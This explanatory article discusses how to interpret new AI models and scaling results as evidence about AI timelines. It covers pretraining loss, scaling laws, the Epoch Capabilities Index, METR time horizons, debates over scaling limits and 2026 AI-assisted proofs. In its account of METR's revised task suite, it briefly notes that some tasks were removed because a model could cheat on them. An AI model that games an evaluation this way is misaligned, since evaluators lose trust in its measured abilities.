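# Reading new AI models and scaling results as evidence about timelines

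## How models are built and how progress between them is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release new ones several times a year. AI forecasters treat each release, and each report from a large training run, as evidence about how soon machines could do most research or most paid work. To weigh that evidence, a reader needs to know how researchers compare models released years apart on a common scale. The reader also needs to know how developers build a model, because an improvement can come from any of several stages.

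### From pretraining to release

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random, so its predictions are useless at first. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text and code through the network, compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions or complete tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this process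 as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

Post-training is everything after that. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm shifts the parameters toward the attempts that scored well. The cheapest grader is a program, which can run a piece of code or compare a number with the known answer. This lets training run at large scale without human graders, which partly explains why models have improved so fast at coding and mathematics. This kind of training also produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

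Vladimir Ivanov's November 2026 post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* roughly estimates how much the later stages add. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) whose base versions were equally good at next-token prediction. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress in that group needed no improvement in next-token prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models.

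A developer or user can also use more compute while the model answers, without changing its parameters. In results from the research group Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on a set of competition mathematics problems without extended thinking, 47% with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens, and 58% with 64,000. A score therefore depends on the thinking budget as well as the model. It is also hard to tell which ingredient produced recent gains, because heavier RL, chains of thought and larger answering budgets all arrived within the same few months, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

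A harness (many researchers say "scaffold") is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits on the number of steps. A model on its own only outputs text. The harness runs a line of that text as a command, adds the result to the prompt and prompts the model for the next step, which lets the model spend hours debugging a program. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. Testers also have to choose a harness, and their choice can change a score even when the model stays the same. The effort they put into getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation.

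Release is the last step, when the developer decides when to publish the model, at which sizes and thinking settings, with what safeguards and under what name. Charts of AI progress mostly use the release date, which is later than the technical achievement, and outsiders seldom know by how much. When OpenAI published measurements of its base models in November 2026, the best model was an internal one it had not released.

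### Why version numbers are a poor guide

No rule connects a model's version number to its size, training compute or ability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 two months later, and an older fit of Epoch AI's capability index (explained later in this section) scored them almost equally, at 136.5 and 136.3. In the same data, the name "GPT-5" covers a family whose smallest member scored about 139 and whose full version scored 150. That gap, between models launched on the same day, is as wide as the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Even "GPT-4" is ambiguous, because the June 2023 version scored more than three points below the March version.

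Version numbers also track pretraining poorly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, but a very large one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The leading digit rose by one each time. Companies choose model names for marketing, so "the jump from 5 to 6" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of progress.

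### Pretraining loss

The most direct measure of a base model is how well it predicts text. Take a passage of T tokens and write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Statisticians call this quantity cross-entropy, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first word, a model has three tokens left to predict. With invented probabilities, the sum goes as follows.

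| Token to predict | Probability given to it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The three penalties add up to 4.605, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.535. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 4.6, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, while a single correct token given a probability of 0.001 adds a penalty of 6.9 before averaging. Doubling the probability of every correct token lowers the loss by 0.69, whatever the starting probabilities.

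A fair comparison of two models' losses requires held-out data, meaning text that neither model was trained on, because a model can partly memorise its training text. The models must also split the text into the same tokens. If a newer model splits a sentence into fewer, longer tokens, it makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token can rise even though its grasp of the sentence is no worse. Don't Worry About the Vase lists this among the obvious difficulties in comparing losses between companies, along with the more basic problem that the measure covers only pretraining and leaves out whatever post-training adds.

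### Scaling laws and effective compute

Pretraining loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers make models larger and train them on more data. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. The version in widest use, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, a and b are positive constants. Researchers estimate them by training many smaller models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choosing the values that best fit the resulting losses. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite data. Both shrink slowly toward zero as N and D grow. The 2022 fit put a at about 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of A/N^a. Training takes roughly six arithmetic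 operations per parameter per token, or 6 × N × D in total, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The formula gives the split between N and D with the lowest loss. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than that split gives, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "the capital of France is" the next token is nearly certain, but after "my favourite colour is" a predictor can do no better than spread its probability sensibly over the colours. Only the part of the loss above E can shrink, so a curve of loss against compute flattens as it nears E even when the law holds perfectly, and flattening alone is not evidence that scaling has stopped working as expected. Researchers can't observe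 E directly. They estimate it in the same fit as the other constants, by extrapolating to sizes that no one has trained, and its value depends on the text and the tokens used. Estimates of how much improvement remains are therefore uncertain.

The scaling law is also limited to predicting loss. It doesn't predict whether a model can write a proof or run a laboratory, so a company can reach the loss it predicted and still find the model less useful than it hoped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, commented on OpenAI's figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

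The constants in a scaling law apply to one training recipe. Better architectures, cleaner data and better optimisers reach the same loss with less compute, and researchers call that gain algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with 5 times the physical compute of its predecessor, using improved methods that need a third of the compute to reach any given loss. The new run has 5 × 3 = 15 times the effective compute of the old one. Anyone with access to the records can calculate the factor of 5 from the chips and hours used. The factor of 3 is an estimate of how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new ones, and it can differ depending on whether they are matched on loss or on some test of ability.

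### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A finished model's capabilities are distinct from its loss, and the usual way to measure them is with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. A model from 2019 scores zero on research-level mathematics, and a model from 2025 gets nearly every simple common-sense question right, so neither score helps distinguish the model from a somewhat better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to put benchmarks of different difficulty on a common scale, which Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

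The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. It assumes that every model m has one ability C, and that every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which examiners call its discrimination. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 73%, one at 160 should score 95% and one at 170 should score 99%. Ability rises by ten points each time, but the gain in score shrinks from 46 percentage points to 22 and then to 4. Someone who watched only that benchmark would conclude that progress had stalled. The statistical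 model is called "two-parameter" because it has two parameters per test, difficulty and slope. Researchers can also fit it to single questions, where it gives the probability that an AI model answers a given question correctly.

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adjusting all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Models with scores on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The calculation doesn't use a model's date or training compute, so any trend over time in the results comes from the benchmark scores.

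The ECI scale is arbitrary, since stretching or shifting all the abilities and difficulties, and adjusting the slopes to match, doesn't change any prediction. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, and a ten-point gap is half the distance between those two models. Epoch AI refits all the parameters whenever new results come in, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

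Ho and colleagues say that a single number doesn't fully describe a model's ability. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and a single index averages out these differences. Some of the underlying scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit this problem, but it acknowledges that training toward popular benchmarks can still inflate a developer's score.

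### METR's time horizon

Because an index number has no everyday meaning, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models against the time people take to do the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that simulates past stock trades takes about eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the longer tasks, had its own staff do the shortest, and generally used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as a task's length. It then ran each AI model on every task about eight times and recorded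 the successes.

Longer tasks go wrong more often. For each model METR fits a curve to that decline:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon at any other success rate p follows by rearranging the formula, and METR (2026) gives it as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Those two figures imply a β close to 1, and the curve then gives a success rate of about 20% on tasks of four hours. The same model thus has a horizon of a quarter of an hour, an hour or four hours, depending on how much failure its user can put up with.

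Time horizons are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and that the AI usually finishes them much faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human baseline is a capable newcomer to the project, who can be much slower than someone who knows it. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

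A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for an AI model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

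The scale is weakest at the top. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. It had human timings for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published a further round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That round added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

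The ECI and the time horizon mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon, and when the ECI was new, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. This agreement is evidence that the calculations are sound, but weaker evidence that the two measures capture ability in general, because both rely heavily on programming and other work with checkable answers.

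### Timelines and the question for each new result

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. To use invented numbers, someone might give "AI can do most research" a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2028, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2050, with the remaining 20% on a later date or never. The milestone has to be explicit, since the same person may expect automated research many years before automated plumbing. Evidence can shift some parts of the distribution more than others. A surprising result might move the 10% date earlier and leave the 80% date unchanged.

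A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, shows the difficulty on a small scale. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative with ten months of the year left. But the 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles.

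Three readings of the record lead to different conclusions about how a new model's score, or a training run reported as a disappointment, should change a timeline.

- **Scaling is reaching its limits.** Extra training compute no longer brings gains worth its cost, so a disappointing run is a sample of what lies ahead and timelines should lengthen.
- **Progress follows a steady trend.** Capability has grown at a roughly constant rate through several changes of method, as in the seven-month doubling of time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured from 2019 to 2025, so a release that lands on the line should hardly move a timeline.
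- **Progress has sped up.** The rate itself has risen, as when OpenAI's pretraining loss began in early 2026 to fall about seven times faster than before, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, so timelines that rest on the older trend are too long.

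## The view that scaling is reaching its limits

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He claimed that bigger and more efficient models would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The view that scaling is reaching its limits is largely a reply to that claim. Its best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, but some of the people who built the early large models now share parts of it.

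### The argument

*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) reprints the core of a March 2022 article, "Deep learning is hitting a wall". The article objected that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which "is not tantamount to the kind of deep comprehension true AI would require". It added that the laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. The field was scornful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." By the end of 2024, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was also telling audiences that scaling laws were not physical laws.

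A fitted curve may not hold beyond the data behind it, but that alone is no reason to expect it to fail at any particular size. Marcus therefore needed evidence of an actual slowdown, and in early 2025 he thought Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 provided it. Grok 3, trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, made up an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. GPT-4.5, which came out of the large OpenAI run known as Orion, disappointed many people.

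The next premise is that human text is finite. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters in late 2024 that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". In a conference talk that December, he compared training data to fossil fuel, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Under the scaling law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, if the number of training tokens, D, stops growing, increasing the model size, N, shrinks only A/N^a, and the loss levels off at E + B/D^b however much compute the developer adds. The most efficient way to use more compute is to increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion, so using a hundred times the compute this way requires about ten times the text. Researchers at Epoch AI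 estimated in 2024 that the world's stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals, which gave him a motive to argue that money had stopped helping. The bigger weakness of the argument is that developers can increase the training data, D, without finding more public human text. They can train on the same text several times, buy private text or have models write more, and RL produces new training data whenever a model attempts a task. The argument therefore depends on how good these substitutes are. Sutskever did not predict that progress would stop, and said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

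Cost would remain a problem even with unlimited text. In DeepMind's 2022 fit, a was about 0.34 and b about 0.28. If a developer splits compute optimally, the part of the loss above E falls as compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), or about −0.154. Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90 times the compute. With unchanged methods and chip prices, a laboratory that had spent $100 million on a run would need about $9 billion for the first halving and over $800 billion for the second, which would remove only half as much loss. In practice, methods improve and chips get cheaper, and no formula gives the value to a user of a given fall in loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, recounts how these laws set off the rapid growth in the size of AI systems, and Ord has since raised a similar worry about the cost of RL.

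Developers once rented only small amounts of compute, but by the 2020s they were negotiating for tens of thousands of chips. To go further, they need new data centres and chip factories, which are expensive and take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the longer wait between planning a model and deploying it will slow investment and therefore the growth of compute. That growth could slow even if every training run met its developer's expectations.

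The last premise is that reliability improves slowly, especially on problems unlike those in training. Marcus argued that developers demonstrated reasoning models on mathematics and code because they could generate huge amounts of verified training data there, and that the method would do less well in the open-ended world. Slow progress on reliability holds models back on long tasks because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it completes 90%, so a small gain per step can also greatly lengthen the tasks a model can handle.

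Current evidence on whether scaling is reaching its limits is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions designed to be hard for AI. But VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), citing the same survey, reports that models able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad still can't reliably tell the time.

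### The AI100 report

In November 2026 an expert panel endorsed part of this argument. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks specialists to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. The panel's first takeaway, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute. The panel sees the frontier shifting toward reasoning and inference-time compute, the compute a model uses while it answers.

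The Stanford study's panel thinks scaling is reaching its limits because new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also notes that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but the benefits don't yet appear in macroeconomic data or company returns.

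The panel did not forecast a slowdown, although Constantin's headline suggests one. The panel's twelfth takeaway is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel describes a change in where the gains come from, which is a weak reason to lengthen a timeline. Its point about data also fits poorly with the pretraining losses OpenAI published the same month, which had begun to fall faster in early 2026.

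### Four claims called "the wall"

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds a more radical position than the AI100 panel. He told a conference in July that large language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His start-up, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn to predict how an environment changes. His position is consistent with his mocking of Marcus's article in 2022, because he was defending deep learning in general, which world models also use. His claim is also quite different from the claim that data is running short. People use "the wall" for at least four claims, which have different consequences for a timeline.

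| Claim | Who has made it | Consequence for a timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stops falling | Sutskever came closest, in late 2024 | Forecasts based on growing pretraining compute move later, unless post-training makes up the difference |
| Loss falls but abilities do not follow | Marcus, in 2022 and early 2025 | Loss and compute say little about the date, so the distribution widens and shifts later |
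| Gains continue but cost too much | The AI100 panel; Marcus, from 2025 | Early dates barely move, because companies have already funded the next models; later dates slip if investment slows |
| The method cannot reach general intelligence | LeCun; Marcus | The date depends on when someone finds another method, so new scores matter little |

Marcus moves between these claims. After GPT-4.5 came out, he wrote that pure scaling would hit a wall "or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns". A forecaster would treat those two outcomes very differently. Marcus also pointed out that one respected forecaster had found the model so underwhelming that he moved his predicted date for AGI later.

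Marcus argues against "pure" scaling, the idea that more data and compute are enough with no other change, and the leading developers have stopped relying on it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but that GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. Pure scaling could therefore have failed as Marcus said without slowing AI progress. Anyone who lengthened a timeline in 2025 because pure scaling had disappointed also had to assume that nothing would replace it.

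### The proofs of 2026

In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The essay discussed that summer's AI results as evidence of both ability and limitations, including an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Three months later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

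Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky's main point is that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Because the problem was chosen beforehand, it is much harder to argue that AI solved whichever famous problem happened to suit it, which was a reasonable suspicion about earlier results.

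In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it won't generalise. Alpöge guided the models for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. The proof was about 250,000 pages long and, as far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new techniques. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, an astonishing feat that led to little else.

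Some of these objections are stronger than others. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines within a week, which weakens the objection about length. Lean and mathlib had been available to every mathematician for years, so they can't explain why the proof arrived in 2026. The Deep Blue comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. Alpöge's guidance matters more, because it means the proof doesn't show that a model can direct months of research by itself.

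Marcus's best point is that computers can check proofs but not most other work. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that if these methods can make AI very good at anything testable, they can make it very good at building better AI. Much of machine-learning research is testable, because it ends in a number such as a loss or a benchmark score. Marcus's objection is therefore a fair reason for caution about when AI will do most paid work, but a much weaker one about when it will automate AI research.

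De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof must give people insight and understanding, which the AI proofs have not done. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but their argument has little bearing on what AI can do. A remark that Noam Brown of OpenAI made after an earlier round of results is more relevant to forecasts. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes him as saying that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, was not building new branches of mathematics.

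Astra's results also bear on the premise about unfamiliar problems. It scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of novel interactive environments, and 99% with a different harness. It beat human performance on 96% of the levels. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He felt vindicated because it solved the environments by writing compact symbolic notes on their state and controls, and he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He still doubted that the skill was robust and expected trouble with open-ended tasks. But if this was the new idea he said AI needed, OpenAI has already found it, and the need for it no longer delays progress. Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works, so outsiders can't tell whether ordinary training produced the skill or OpenAI added something.

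Of the four claims, the proofs most weaken the claim that abilities fail to follow. It is no longer tenable for work that a computer can check, though it may still hold for other work. The proofs aren't direct evidence about whether loss stops falling, but the loss curves published in 2026 are, and they are still going down. The proofs don't affect the claim about cost, because a proof in pure mathematics brings in little revenue. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, and argues that models may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. The proofs also don't refute the claim that the method cannot reach general intelligence, since that claim is compatible with any number of successes short of that goal.

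### What would count against each claim

New, larger runs would count against the claim that loss stops falling if their loss on held-out text landed on or below the curve fitted to smaller runs. OpenAI's 2026 figures already provide much of this evidence. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now published its own curve, with a warning that loss does not capture the gains from RL.

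To test whether abilities follow loss, researchers could give two base models the same post-training and compare them on work that has no automatic grader. If the model with the lower loss did clearly better, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models is a partial test. It suggests that about half of their progress came with better prediction, but the index it uses consists mostly of questions with checkable answers.

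The claim about cost would fail if developers regularly earned back the full cost of a model before its successor replaced it. It would also weaken if strong models needed less compute, and there is already some sign that they do. Wissner-Gross relays a statement that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations, less than a tenth of what Transformer calculates GPT-5's pretraining would have needed on the old trend.

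The claim that the method cannot reach general intelligence is the hardest to find evidence against, because its supporters can credit each success to something other than the method, as Marcus did with Astra. For a fair test, a sceptic would need to name in advance a task that no system built on a language model will be able to do. Two good candidates would be founding a new branch of mathematics and working reliably in a business for months with nobody checking the output. If such a system then did the task, the claim would lose most of its force.

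## The view that progress follows a steady trend

Other forecasters judge a new model more by how far it falls from a trend line fitted to earlier models than by whether it impresses people. On this view, sceptics read too much into Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and enthusiasts read too much into any model that beats its rivals by a wide margin.

### Why progress might be smooth

A model's ability depends on the number of chips its developer has, the quality of the training data, improvements in methods, and funding. Most of these change gradually, since companies plan data centres years ahead and many improvements in method are small. The effects of these factors multiply, so they add up on a logarithmic scale, and a sum of many separate contributions usually changes more steadily than any one of them. A laboratory that makes little progress on data in one year may still improve its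 optimisers, and if it makes little progress on anything, a competitor probably will.

Individual releases still scatter around the trend line, partly because companies choose their release dates and partly because tests are noisy. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a measured time horizon at about a factor of two in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, a model measured at twice its true horizon would look seven months ahead of the trend. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

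Several deviations in a row on the same side of the trend are stronger evidence than one. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that four models of 2025 (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) reached their horizons one to three months earlier than the seven-month trend predicted. A three-month lead means a horizon only 35% longer than expected, which is well within the error of one measurement. But if each model had been equally likely to land above or below the trend, the chance of all four landing above it would have been only one in 16. That suggests progress was faster than the trend, though three of the four models came from OpenAI, so they are hardly independent. CivAI thinks OpenAI led because it was willing to release models that take many minutes to answer.

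Marketing also distorts how people judge new models. GPT-5's name encouraged people to expect a leap, so it disappointed them even though it was slightly ahead of the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

### The doubling times

The seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper came from 13 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. Extending that trend, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. That is a doubling about every three and a half months.

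Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/7), or 3.3. A doubling time of three and a half months multiplies it by 2^(12/3.5), or 10.8. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. A year later, the slower trend gives 16 hours, or two working days, and the faster one gives 54 hours, or nearly seven working days. After two years, the slower trend gives 54 hours and the faster one about 580. The slower trend reaches one working month around October 2028, and the faster one around May 2027.

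When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it also removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or a model could cheat on them. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models and refitted the trend. The growth figures in this table follow from METR's doubling times.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in one year, old and new |
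|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× and 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× and 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× and 17× |

The first row hardly changed because METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the other rows the doubling time fell by about a fifth, although the old and new fits used mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new trend measures a slightly different thing.

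The doubling time in current use is about four months. Newsroom America reports this figure for METR's chart before the November update, and it is close to the 131 days in the table. The outlet also reports that some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially since then.

### Which stretch of data is the trend?

Every fit in the table is a straight line through METR's data on a logarithmic scale, but the predicted growth over a year ranges from 3.6 to 17 times, so a forecaster who says that progress is "on trend" has to specify which trend.

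Estimates of the doubling time are more stable when they use a longer record. Suppose someone estimates it from just the first and last models in a six-year record, about ten doublings apart. If the last measurement is wrong by a factor of two, the count of doublings is off by one, and a true doubling time of seven months comes out somewhere between 6.4 and 7.8 months. Over a single year, which contains only 1.7 doublings, the same error gives anything from 4.4 to 17 months. But the six-year record runs from GPT-2 to reasoning models, and if the rate changed along the way, an average over the whole record would take years to show it.

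Cotra's forecast for 2026 had this problem. The long-run rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the median to 24 because the recent rate might be faster. The fastest fit in the table, which METR published two weeks later, would have implied more than 80 hours. That fit was no more reliable, because it used the fewest models. METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the new suite's trend since 2023, but none for the trend since 2024.

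Some of the apparent speed-up since 2024 may also come from measuring difficulty in human minutes. Fithian's reanalysis found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Much of that increase was within the range where longer tasks are barely harder. If this explains part of the speed-up, the 89-day figure would be a poor guide to future growth.

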